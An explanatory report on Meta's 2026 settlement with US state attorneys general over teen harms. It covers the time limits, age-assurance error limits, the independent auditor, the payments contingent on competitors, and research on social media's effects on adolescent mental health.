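The attorneys general credited the settlement to their coalition and their strong performance at trial. William Tong of Connecticut said Meta knew the states "have them dead to rights". Swift and Dinzeo (2026) wrote in *Meta struggled to overcome damning testimony before record US settlement* that the day before the settlement might have been Meta's worst in court all year. Mosseri was due back on the stand the next morning, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify later.

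The testimony can explain only part of the timing. The talks very probably began before Mosseri testified, because an agreement with 51 governments, with detailed rules for two products and a ten-year payment schedule, must have taken far longer than one night to negotiate. His damaging testimony and the prospect of Zuckerberg being questioned under oath may have hurried the last stage, but that is an inference.

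The earlier losses don't explain the timing well either. Meta had five months after the March verdicts to settle with the states and still went to trial. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, who thinks the companies have decent defenses, particularly on whether a specific feature caused a plaintiff's harm, but fear that juries won't be receptive to such a nuanced argument. His explanation fits the Los Angeles cases better than the Oakland one, where the judge had the final say. But she had already rejected most of Meta's arguments, so Meta may have expected to lose at trial and have to rely on an appeal.

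Meta had reasonable grounds for appeal, since the Ninth Circuit had not decided whether Section 230 barred the claims. By settling, it gave up the chance to win that argument against the states but avoided the risk of a penalty that nobody could predict. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, had already warned investors that the year's youth trials "may ultimately result in a material loss", and $2.4 billion in legal expenses had contributed to a rare fall in quarterly profit.

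The settlement also ended many cases at once. A trial of 14 more states' claims was planned for February 2027, and Tennessee's case was already being tried in state court. Without a settlement, Meta's executives would have had to answer questions about the same documents repeatedly. A finding against Meta in Oakland could have helped the individuals and school districts suing in the same court.

Meta publicly explained the settlement by saying that teenagers use many apps and need rules that cover the whole industry. But the law professor Carolina Rossini (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the deal costs Meta little and puts pressure on its rivals. The terms that tie part of the payment to competitors fit her reading but do not prove Meta's motive.

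Meta seems to have settled with the states mainly because the deal ended so many cases and the penalties were uncertain. The trial testimony probably affected only when it settled.

### What is still in court

Individuals brought most of the remaining cases. California's state courts have more than 3,000 cases, and the federal MDL has more than 3,000 others, including the school districts'. Meta was still appealing the K.G.M. verdict in November.

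In the second Los Angeles bellwether, a Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta in July. Meta said the evidence showed that he averaged only minutes a day on its apps and had created most of his accounts after hiring a lawyer. The next trial was to combine the cases of two teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled with both in the autumn, followed by Meta at the end of October and Snap on November 2, in the week set for opening statements. The terms are confidential.

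Eric Goldman told Bansal that these settlements defeat much of the purpose of bellwether trials, because they leave both sides without the data they need to value the other cases. With one verdict and one reported school settlement, any estimate is very rough. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. If Meta paid each of the 1,200 remaining school districts the $9 million it reportedly paid Breathitt County, it would owe $10.8 billion. Many of the individual cases are probably weaker than K.G.M.'s, but many of the districts are much larger than Breathitt County. The Tucson school district's trial, due in January 2027, may produce a second verdict.

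Among the states, Florida is still pursuing its own case, and New Mexico is defending its $942 million judgment on appeal.

Among Meta's competitors, TikTok has made the largest known settlements since August. On August 21 the US Justice Department announced that TikTok would pay $400 million to end a 2024 lawsuit over children's privacy, according to PBS News' *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (2026). Of that, $100 million is due only after a court cancels an earlier order against Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor. In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. Alabama's case had been due to go to trial that month, and the state's attorney general had expected it to be the first state trial against TikTok.

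## What must Meta change, and who checks that it does?

The agreement took effect on August 27, 2026, the first business day after Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed it, but Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the changes. The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to court documents that PPC Land (2026) examined, and settled many small details. For example, a teenager must be able to find the switch that turns off autoplay within three taps or swipes.

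The new rules protect users under 18 in the states and territories that signed. They do not apply in Florida or New Mexico, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta’s Teen Safeguards on Facebook, Instagram Apply Only to US* (2026) reports that they do not apply abroad. Texas has a separate deal with a similar two-hour limit, overnight block and school-hours mute.

### Limits on time

Each day a teenager gets two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined. After that, Meta must shut off most of both apps until midnight in the device's time zone. Messaging, the settings menu, and video or audio lasting at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours and stay available afterwards.

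The two-hour limit applies mainly to feeds, stories and short videos, so teenagers could spend a good deal longer than that in the apps. A teenager who has spent two hours on Reels, Instagram's short videos, can still watch a 25-minute video and then chat with friends for the rest of the evening. To exempt a video of 22 minutes or more, Meta must be highly confident that nobody padded it to reach that length, and compilations of shorter clips do not qualify.

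Meta must not steer teenagers toward these exceptions. When the two hours run out, it cannot suggest opening messages, watching a long video or switching to another Meta app. It can show a neutral notice that other parts of the app still work, and it can keep the badge for unread messages.

Linked accounts share one time allowance, so a teenager cannot get more time by switching between them. Meta must also use what it calls soft matching, comparing device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find unlinked accounts that seem to belong to the same teenager. Those accounts share the allowance too, and Meta must report each year on how well the matching works.

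Only a parent who supervises the teenager's account can relax the limit. Meta must first ask that parent how long the change should last: today only, a week, 30 days, or until someone changes it back. If no parent sets up supervision, the limit stays on, whereas the Take a Break reminder was optional at first. The rule is also stricter than Meta's Teen Accounts, the protective settings introduced in 2024. Only users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen those, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026).

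Teenagers will not be able to post or view their feeds, stories or Reels between midnight and 6 a.m., though they can still send messages. A parent can also lift this block. Meta must turn off push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., except for urgent notices about account security or platform integrity.

The school-hours rule is weaker. From 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between August 15 and June 15, Meta must mute notifications, except those for direct messages or security. A student can still open Instagram in class unless a parent has blocked everything except messaging during those hours.

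Meta must also interrupt long sessions. Teenagers will get a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use, and a pause when their total for the day reaches 60 minutes and again at 90. The pauses must be at least as prominent as examples attached to the agreement, and must become longer or more noticeable as the day's use increases. Meta can redesign them, but it must give the auditor data on how they perform among heavier users. To be presumed compliant, it must also assess the pauses, consider changes, and record what it changed or why it changed nothing.

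The daily limit and overnight block last five years, although most of the agreement lasts ten. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all take on similar duties, stricter limits will replace Meta's original ones and can continue to the end of the ten years. Otherwise, the limits will expire soon after a child who is eight now turns 13.

### Feeds, likes, filters and parental controls

Teenagers will be able to choose a home feed that shows only accounts they follow or have befriended, in chronological order. Meta can keep its personalized feed as the default, but it must offer the alternative within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. When it does, it may not preselect or favor either answer. Autoplay also stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off. A parent can require either the chronological feed or that autoplay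 stay off.

The rule on like counts is stronger. Meta must hide like and reaction counts from teenagers by default, on their own posts and on everyone else's, and only a supervising parent can turn the counts back on. This is close to what Meta's own researchers recommended in Project Daisy.

Meta must also stop teenagers from applying filters that change a face in ways that only cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup could achieve. The agreement still allows filters that add ordinary makeup or smooth skin, as long as they do not alter the structure of the face or meaningfully change skin tone. It also allows obvious exaggerations and filters that turn the user into an animal or a fictional character. It will be hard to decide whether a filter that slims a nose slightly is allowed, so the states agreed to send Meta examples and guidance.

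The filters were among the few features on which the states' unfairness claim had survived, but Meta's concession on them is one of its smaller ones. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company already blocked teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters, and only the ban on extreme makeup is new. Meta also describes several other protections as current practice that it will maintain, including private accounts by default, limits on contact from suspicious adults, and content settings modeled on a 13+ film rating.

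Meta promises to keep it easy to report harmful content and to work on answering reports faster. It will also regularly measure how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. The choice of measure will matter, as it did in the dispute over Meta's bullying figures.

Meta will give parents who use its supervision tools more information than they get now. It will tell them when their child links a second account, interacts with a potentially suspicious account, or tries to change a protective setting, and it will give them regular updates on the child's use.

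### How Meta must decide who is a teenager

None of these protections applies to a 15-year-old whom Instagram classifies as an adult. Meta must therefore introduce age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age) for every user in the participating states within a year of the effective date. EFF (2026) describes the result as sorting everyone into adults, 13- to 17-year-olds and children under 13. It objects that this requires more personal data from adults too, which is part of a wider dispute over privacy.

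Meta can license a method from an outside vendor or build its own. Either way, the agreement limits the share of teenagers whom Meta may wrongly classify as 18 or older. The table converts those percentages into numbers of users.

| Teenagers per 1,000 whom Meta may wrongly treat as adults | Vendor's method, after one year | Meta's own method, after one year | Meta's own method, after two years |
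|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 to 15 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Aged 16 to 17 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

Meta may do better than these maximums, but they allow a lot of mistakes. If Meta had equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, its own methods could wrongly pass about 98 of every 1,000 after one year and 70 after two. A vendor's method could wrongly pass 58. For the youngest teenagers, Meta's own systems never have to become as accurate as a vendor's.

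The limits count teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults, but not adults whom it mistakes for teenagers. A company could therefore meet any such limit by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a teenager, though many adults would then have to prove their age. Meta has a commercial reason not to go that far.

The limits also exclude circumvention, such as a teenager getting an older brother to sit for a face scan. If 50 of 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 got adult accounts by cheating, more than 180 of the 1,000 could have adult accounts in the first year without Meta's own method exceeding the 14 percent limit.

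Meta has separate duties to make cheating harder. A user can complete a given type of age check no more than three times in 24 hours, four times in a month and six times in two years, counting all the accounts that Meta can match to that person. These limits matter because each extra attempt gives a minor another chance to be passed by mistake. If a check wrongly passed a 17-year-old 10 percent of the time and every attempt were independent, the 17-year-old would have about a 47 percent chance of passing at least once in six attempts. The real figure for face scans is probably lower, since the same face tends to get a similar estimate each time.

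Meta must also watch for behavior suggesting that a user it has classified as an adult is a teenager, and ask for another age check. It must treat anyone who refuses as a teenager, along with any new user whose age it has not assessed within 14 days, whatever birth date they gave. This largely reverses the incentive COPPA gave platforms not to know their users' ages.

New York has stricter rules on cheating, requiring platforms to be able to detect circumvention with 98 percent accuracy, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York also sets error limits for five age bands, from 0.1 percent for children seven and under to 15 percent for 17-year-olds. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* warns against ranking these limits against the settlement's, because each set leaves out different kinds of difficult cases. New York's rule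 takes effect on January 25, 2027, and Meta will presumably have to satisfy both the rule and the settlement there.

### Finding children under 13

Children under 13 may not hold accounts, so Meta must find and remove any they have. By late February 2027, it must have a simpler way to report an underage user inside the app. When it investigates an account, it must look for signs of age in the user's posts and comments. If it finds none, it must presume that the user is under 13 unless it has reliable evidence that the report was malicious. After removing a child's account, it must check the child's friends for other underage users and use soft matching to find any other accounts the child has.

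The more ambitious duty is to build an AI model that predicts which users are under 13. Meta has a year to develop and test a prototype. It must then set its own target for how many accounts to remove in the second year, use the model across all accounts to help meet that target, and repeat the process for the third year. The auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable and checks the number of removals Meta certifies.

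If Meta misses the target, it must explain why and describe how it plans to change the model. That is a mild consequence, given that Meta chose the target. The number of removals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many children are on the service, because a drop could mean that fewer children had signed up or that Meta was finding fewer of them.

Training such a model requires data about children, which COPPA restricts. The states therefore gave up their COPPA claims over data that Meta keeps solely to find and remove under-13s. Meta may not use this data for advertising, marketing or tuning its algorithms. ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on the states giving up these claims and on the FTC continuing to apply its policy on enforcing COPPA. If the FTC, which did not join the settlement, changed that policy, Meta could stop work on the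 model without breaching the agreement.

### Can Meta be trusted to judge its users' ages?

Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy advocacy group, argues that much of the settlement rests on systems that Meta builds and runs "with a commercial interest in the answer." A teenager whom Meta classifies as an adult can scroll all night and see more advertising. Kopp says in the center's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that checking whether the two-hour limit works on a teen account is easy, but checking how Meta decided which accounts belong to teenagers is much harder. She wants people outside Meta to have real access to those systems.

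The agreement provides some of that. Each year, an accredited outside tester must test every age assurance method, including Meta's own. The tests must compare results by age, race, gender and disability, and tests of methods that use photos or video must vary the pose and lighting. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in 2025 that facial age estimation is more likely to misclassify people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

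Meta also has a legal incentive to buy a method instead of building one. If it uses a certified vendor's method exactly as tested, does not interfere with it and gives the testers complete information, it is presumed to comply with the age assurance rules. It gets no such presumption for its own methods and must supervise them continuously. But its own methods have looser error limits, and it already has the data and staff to build them.

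The testing rules address much, but not all, of Kopp's criticism. An outsider can test a face scan using photographs of people whose ages are known. A system that infers age from friendships and behavior is harder to test independently, because the tester probably needs Meta's data. Even an accurate test will not reveal how many teenagers pass by cheating, because the error rate does not count them.

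Kopp's larger proposal is to hold a company responsible for what its system does and require it to show that it is not using prohibited practices on the children it reaches. This would not depend on identifying individual children. The agreement moves slightly in that direction by treating new users of unknown age as teenagers, but much still depends on whether a user is classified as an adult.

### The auditor

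An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the changes. Meta must agree on the auditor with a committee that represents the states, made up of up to six attorneys general's offices from both political parties. Either side can therefore reject a candidate, which should rule out an obvious ally of Meta but also anyone the company considers hostile.

The auditor can interview staff, examine systems and see raw data, internal documents and messages, as long as they are reasonably relevant to how Meta is implementing the terms. The main exception is legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from Meta's lawyers. The auditor can still see much more than the public or most regulators normally do.

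The auditor reports to the states' committee and can take concerns to it directly. The public gets summaries, so parents will probably learn the auditor's main conclusions without seeing the internal data behind them. Researchers may get another source of information because, according to IAPP, Meta says the settlement will set up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, and that it will share data with the foundation from users who consent.

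If the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a serious failing in how Meta meets its duties, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Tech Policy Press reports that the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told the site that the monitoring would ensure the protections "are actually effective." That may be too much to expect, because the auditor evaluates whether Meta has implemented the terms, and Meta could implement them fully without making teenagers any healthier.

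The auditor's work is due to end 120 days after the fifth annual report. Most of Meta's duties, including keeping likes hidden and maintaining its age checks, continue until August 2036, so no auditor will monitor them for roughly the last four years. The states can still enforce the agreement then, but they will have less inside information about whether Meta is following it.

Other plaintiffs, such as individuals and school districts, could also ask a court to make Meta hand over the records it creates for the auditor. These include its test results, annual certifications, and written reasons for rejecting an improvement. ComplexDiscovery says these records could become an important target in later lawsuits, though Meta could object that they are confidential or irrelevant. The possibility gives Meta a reason to take the auditor's findings seriously, and perhaps also to be careful about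 what it writes down.

### Taking Meta to court

The auditor cannot punish Meta. If a corrective plan fails or the states disagree with Meta about what the agreement requires, the states have to ask a judge to enforce it. According to JURIST, the courts that enter the consent judgments keep the power to enforce or modify them. Because each signatory needs its own judgment, Gonzalez Rogers may not hear every dispute, and courts in different states could interpret the same clause differently.

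Some breaches would be easy to prove. A state could set up a test account for a 14-year-old and see whether Instagram still works at 2 a.m. Other duties mostly require Meta to make an effort and document it. To show that Meta had violated its duty to improve soft matching, for example, a state would need detailed evidence about what the company could reasonably have done. The auditor's access to internal documents would be most useful in these cases.

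The error limits fall in between. They are precise, and Meta's results in annual tests can be compared with them. But if Meta used a vendor's method and met the conditions for the presumption, the states would have to overcome that presumption to prove a violation. Peter Jackson, a data and intellectual property lawyer quoted by ComplexDiscovery, said the age assurance terms had the hallmarks of a "heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation." The talks lasted two years, so it is doubtful that they were hasty, but parts of the text could well lead to disputes.

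### The timetable, and what Meta has done so far

All the main deadlines count from August 27, 2026.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| Late October 2026 | The auditor's term begins, and the states give Meta examples of banned filters |
| Late December 2026 | Pauses during long sessions, and the choice of a non-personalized feed |
| Late February 2027 | Most other product changes, including the daily limit and overnight block, and new methods of finding under-13s |
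| Late August 2027 | Age assurance for all users, the first error limits, and a prototype of the under-13 model |
| Late August 2028 | Lower error limits for Meta's own methods |
| Late February 2032 | The daily limit and overnight block expire if competitors have not accepted similar ones and Meta did not start early |
| Late August 2036 | Most remaining duties end |

The time limits are due six months before full age assurance. During those months, a teenager who gave a false birth date could avoid the two-hour limit unless Meta had already worked out their age by other means.

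Meta has started to address that problem. On November 9, 2026, it announced that it was extending an AI age-estimation system to Instagram users worldwide. The system looks for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, even if they list an adult birth date, and moves them into Teen Accounts. Meta expects this to add millions of teenagers to Teen Accounts. It plans to bring the system to Facebook and later to Threads, its text-based social network, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026).

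Meta linked the expansion to its agreement with the attorneys general, although the agreement requires nothing outside the United States. In Australia, Meta is also using an age range that Apple supplies as an extra check. The agreement requires Meta to use reliable age signals from Apple's and Google's operating systems and app stores, and the auditor can advise on whether those signals are reliable. Meta has long wanted app stores to do more of this work, and it still lobbies for laws that would make them verify users' ages.

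The announcement did not include an error rate. The first figures the states can compare with the agreement's limits are due by late August 2027.

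## How much will Meta pay, and what depends on its competitors?

Published totals for Meta's payment range from $12.1 billion to $18 billion. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2026) found three figures for the guaranteed part alone. The District of Columbia's attorney general gave $12.1 billion, Connecticut's gave $12.19 billion, and Meta gave $12.7 billion.

Texas probably explains most of the difference between Meta's figures and the District's. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including about $5.3 billion that depends on its competitors, and counts Texas as a participant. The District's figures, $12.1 billion plus a contingent $5 billion, cover only the 51 signatories. If about 30 percent of Texas's money is also contingent, the two sets of figures match to within rounding. The District's figure and Connecticut's differ by less than $100 million, which could be due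 to rounding or to the agreement's $75 million cost fund.

| Payment | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments | About $12.1 billion | The 51 signatories' claims over harm to minors |
| Contingent instalments | About $5 billion, or $5.3 billion on Meta's count | The same claims, but due only if competitors join |
| Cost fund | $75 million | Costs |
| Texas | More than $1 billion | Texas's separate settlement |
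| Cambridge Analytica | $459 million | Older privacy claims |

The last payment settles claims unrelated to children, over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Most of the signatories settled these claims at the same time as those over harms to children and will share the $459 million, according to the platform law scholar Daphne Keller (2026) in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. California had already settled its own Cambridge Analytica lawsuit in December 2025.

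### What the payments cost Meta

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to India Currents, and its profit was about $60 billion. The table compares the payments with those figures, assuming Meta pays in ten equal instalments starting a year after the settlement.

| | Guaranteed payments only | With the contingent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Total over ten years | $12.1 billion | $17.1 billion |
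| Each year | $1.21 billion | $1.71 billion |
| Share of 2025 revenue | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Share of 2025 profit | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Present value at 5% a year | $9.3 billion | $13.2 billion |

The yearly cost is therefore close to the "1% tax" in the title of Carolina Rossini's article only if Meta also owes the contingent payment. A guaranteed instalment alone is less than 0.5% of Meta's 2026 revenue, which will be about $255 billion if the fourth quarter matches the company's forecast. The yearly cost will also shrink as a share of revenue if Meta keeps growing.

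The last row of the table shows what the payments are worth today. Meta can invest the money until it is due, so later payments cost it less. At 5 percent a year, the tenth instalment of $1.21 billion is worth about $740 million now. The figure in the contingent column is slightly too high, because those instalments would probably start later.

Meta's accounts give a similar figure. The company recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the agreement in the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that operating profit was $12.99 billion and would have been $22.88 billion without the charge. Discounting Meta's guaranteed total of $12.7 billion at 5 percent gives $9.8 billion, so the charge looks like a present value, although Meta may also have set aside some of the money earlier.

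The charge cut Meta's third-quarter earnings almost in half, from $7.40 to $3.83 per share (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The shares still rose 2.9 percent in after-hours trading. Meta had told investors in August to expect a charge of roughly $10 billion.

Tax deductions could reduce the cost further. US law stops companies from deducting most of what they pay a government over an alleged violation, but it makes an exception for restitution, which is money paid to repair a harm. To qualify, the settlement must identify the payment as restitution, and the company must be able to show that it is. The agreement's tax clause labels at least half of Meta's payments as restitution. At the federal rate of 21 percent, deducting half of $12.1 billion would save Meta about $1.3 billion over ten years.

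Meta seems to expect less tax relief than that. The $9.89 billion charge lowered its earnings per share by an amount equal to about $9.2 billion across all its shares, which implies about $0.7 billion in tax relief. Deducting half the charge would have saved about $1 billion.

The label does not give injured teenagers a right to any of the money. All of it goes to governments.

### What triggers the contingent payment

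Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if its competitors meet two conditions:

1. Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under duties equivalent to Meta's, including time limits, age assurance and audits. The agreement's phrase is "substantively equivalent obligations", as Tech Policy Press reports.
2. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states a comparable sum. Snap earns nowhere near that much, so this condition is aimed at TikTok and at YouTube's owner, Google. Meta puts the matching sum at about $5.3 billion for each of them.

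Half of Meta's contingent payment depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If all three companies accepted the duties but only Google paid, Meta would apparently owe about $2.65 billion.

Most published accounts simplify these conditions. Meta's announcement and a second Fortune (2026) article name only TikTok and YouTube. Calvert mentions only Google and TikTok, which he says the agreement calls "core industry members". Those are the two companies that would have to pay, but Snap, which these accounts leave out, could block the whole payment by refusing the time limits. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) names all three, but says all of them would have to pay similar penalties. Connecticut's press release also gives that impression. Meta's summary leaves out the audits, which may be one of the harder terms for a competitor to accept.

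### The stricter limits

If its competitors join, Meta must tighten its own limits. Teenagers would get 60 minutes a day on each service instead of two hours across both, and the overnight block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., nine hours instead of six.

WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* describes the change as a cut from two hours to one. That is correct for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose no time. The limits also apply to each company separately. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube each allowed an hour, a teenager could still spend four hours a day scrolling on those three apps and Instagram.

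The longer overnight block may make more difference, because many teenagers sleep through most of the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., but far fewer are asleep at 10 p.m.

### What Meta and its competitors stand to gain

Meta does reasonably well whatever its competitors do. If any of them refuses to join, Meta keeps about $5 billion and its looser limits, which expire in 2032. If they all join, Meta pays about $500 million more a year, or 0.25 percent of its 2025 revenue, and accepts the stricter limits. In return, a teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram will find a similar limit on TikTok.

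Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, although it will owe more money if they do. Meta may worry more about losing teenagers to them than about the extra payment. Or it may expect them to refuse, in which case it would owe nothing extra and the appeal would make its competitors look bad.

Calvert thinks the provision may give Google and TikTok a reason to settle. They can each pay about $5.3 billion and change their products, or wait for the states to sue. That payment is less than half of what Meta has guaranteed, and the threat of a lawsuit is credible. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said "You're next" to TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

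But each competitor also has a reason to delay. The first to accept time limits will have to compete for teenagers with companies that have none. Those that wait may gain users from Meta once its two-hour limit starts in early 2027. Snap would not have to match Meta's payment, but losing teenagers' time could hurt a smaller company more than a fine would.

### What the states stand to gain

The states would receive about $5.3 billion from Google, the same from TikTok, and up to $5.3 billion more from Meta. So for every dollar they get from a competitor on these terms, they would get about 50 cents more from Meta. California's share of Meta's money would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

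This bonus depends on what the competitor agrees to do as well as on what it pays. Suppose Google offered the states $8 billion and an end to endless scrolling for teenagers, but no daily time limit. Some child safety experts might prefer that to Meta's terms, but Meta would pay none of the bonus. The states could still accept such a deal, but they would give up billions of dollars.

TikTok has already made a rival offer. Keller reports that its September settlement with Alabama guarantees the state $116.2 million and adds $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Some of the settlement's wording is identical to the Meta agreement's, but she considers its product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison.

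Alabama also signed the Meta agreement, so it could receive two bonuses that create conflicting incentives. The average signatory's share of Meta's contingent payment is about $98 million, and only half of that depends on TikTok's payment. If Alabama's share is near the average, it has much more to gain from persuading other states to accept TikTok's terms than from holding TikTok to Meta's terms.

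### The matching clauses

Two other clauses in the Meta agreement link it to later deals. One lets the states that signed claim matching terms if Meta later gives another state a better deal. Without this clause, states would have had a reason to refuse the August agreement and hold out for more.

The clause also makes it expensive for Meta to offer Florida a better deal. The guaranteed payments come to roughly $42 per resident of the signatories, and at that rate Florida would get about $1 billion. If Meta offered Florida $2 billion and had to raise every other state to the same rate, it would owe those states about $12 billion more. The exact cost would depend on how a court compared the two deals, but Florida will probably have to win its case to get much more than the others did.

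New Mexico raises a similar problem. Its $942 million in awards over harm to children comes to about $440 per resident, ten times the signatories' rate. The awards are court judgments, not a deal, but Meta might want to settle instead of pursuing its appeal. If the clause covered such a settlement, the other states could be entitled to more money even if New Mexico accepted much less than $942 million.

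The second clause lets Meta have the same terms if a competitor obtains softer ones from the states. This gives an attorney general negotiating with TikTok or Google another reason to insist on Meta's terms, because a concession to one company may also weaken the limits on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's deal with Alabama is an obvious one for Meta to cite, but Meta would have to show that TikTok's terms are softer and that a deal with a single state is enough to trigger the clause.

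### Does this level the field, or is Meta writing its competitors' rules?

The argument for similar duties across the industry is strong, because teenagers who face a limit on one app will spend some of that time on others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that Meta was only part of "an industry-wide problem", OPB reported. A legislature that wanted to limit teenagers' scrolling would probably apply the limit to TikTok as well as Instagram.

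Keller objects mainly to the payment. She describes it as a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing specific rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for it. Calvert lists a related criticism, that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company used a lawsuit to shape regulation in its own interest.

A defender of the deal could call the same money a discount from a full price of $17.1 billion, with Meta paying $5 billion less for as long as it has to compete under limits that its competitors do not have. That is a reasonable way to compensate Meta for going first, but it gives the states the same incentive as a bounty, because they still receive more if they get other companies to accept Meta's terms.

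The states won several of those terms despite Meta's resistance, including hiding like counts by default. But Google, TikTok and Snap were not defendants in the states' case and took no part in negotiating the agreement that is now the starting point for their own.

Some of the terms favor Meta, and others could help its competitors. The limit is 60 minutes per service, so Meta, which owns two services, can get up to two hours of a teenager's day, while TikTok can get only one hour. But if the competitors' limits have the same exceptions as Meta's, Snapchat will benefit from the exception for messaging, and YouTube from the exception for videos of at least 22 minutes. TikTok would probably lose the most, since short videos make up most of its feed.

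The stricter second phase already does much to keep competition fair, because it ties Meta's limits to those of its competitors without any payment to the states. The contingent payment is harder to justify. It may speed up settlements with the rest of the industry, but it also gives the states a financial reason to prefer Meta's remedies before anyone knows how well they work.

### How the states may spend the money

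The states have wide discretion over how they spend the payments. Meta says the money can fund youth online safety programs "among other state priorities". The New Mexico judge, by contrast, reserved most of his award for treating young people.

Keller calculates that the average signatory will get about $235 million in guaranteed money over the ten years, or $333 million if Meta owes the full amount. The shares vary widely and are not simply proportional to population. India Currents reports that New Jersey expects at least $525 million, Massachusetts $366 million and Virginia $353 million. That is about $55 per resident in New Jersey and $40 in Virginia, compared with about $38 in California.

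Even California's share, the largest, is modest compared with the cost of public services for children. The state is guaranteed $1.5 billion over ten years, or $150 million a year. If it spent all of that on its 5.8 million public school students, it would have about $26 per student per year. A school of 1,000 students would get about $26,000 a year, which would not pay for a full-time counselor.

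## Did the platforms harm children, and will the required changes help?

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had harmed one young woman, and a New Mexico judge found that Meta's services had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. The Oakland trial ended before anyone decided whether social media had harmed children in the other states. Scientists disagree about the harm, partly because they often study different questions. Social media could make the average teenager slightly less happy, or it could leave the average unchanged while seriously harming a minority. Either could be true even if endless feeds and like counts cause none of the harm. Researchers have measured the average effect many times, but they know much less about the worst-affected children, and less still about the effects of individual features, which are what the settlement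 changes.

### The average effect

Teenagers who use social media more tend to have slightly worse mental health. In a March 2026 review, Samantha Teague and her colleagues combined 153 studies of digital media. The correlations between social media use and problems such as depression, thoughts of self-harm and substance use ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, according to HealthDay's *Digital media tied to risks for child, adolescent mental health and development* (2026). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in these problems among children, and 0.09 accounts for less than 1 percent.

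JAMA's *Major meta-analysis links social media to worse youth mental health* (2026) notes that the studies followed the same children over time. This helps show whether heavy use came before the problems, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as trouble at home, led to both.

Facebook's early history offers a better test, because students could not choose when the service reached their college. From 2004, it opened to one group of US colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to a long-running health survey before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges that were still waiting as the comparison. Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This is roughly a fifth of the effect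 that other research finds losing a job has on mental health.

These were college students, and Facebook was much simpler then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Facebook had profiles and friends but no feed of content.

Researchers have also paid people to stop using social media. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly chose some of about 2,700 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Another experiment, which Allcott and others released in 2025, covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks rated their emotional state 0.060 standard deviations higher than people who left for one week. For Instagram the gain was 0.041 standard deviations,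 and it came mostly from women under 25. The participants were all adults, so neither experiment shows how leaving would affect children.

A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers are depressed, that depression has a correlation of 0.15 with social media use, and that both follow a bell curve. About 16 percent of teenagers whose use is two standard deviations above average would then be depressed. If social media caused the whole difference, it would be seriously harming the heaviest users, even though use would be a poor predictor of any one teenager's mood.

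### The argument over how large the harm is

Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, of New York University's business school, are the best-known advocates of the view that the harm is large. They argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) that it is large enough to have changed mental health across whole populations. They treat the issue like a civil lawsuit and set out seven lines of evidence. According to *Mountains of Evidence*, on After Babel, the website where they publish their work, three lines concern direct harms to adolescents and four concern depression and anxiety, including evidence on what happens when people cut back on social media.

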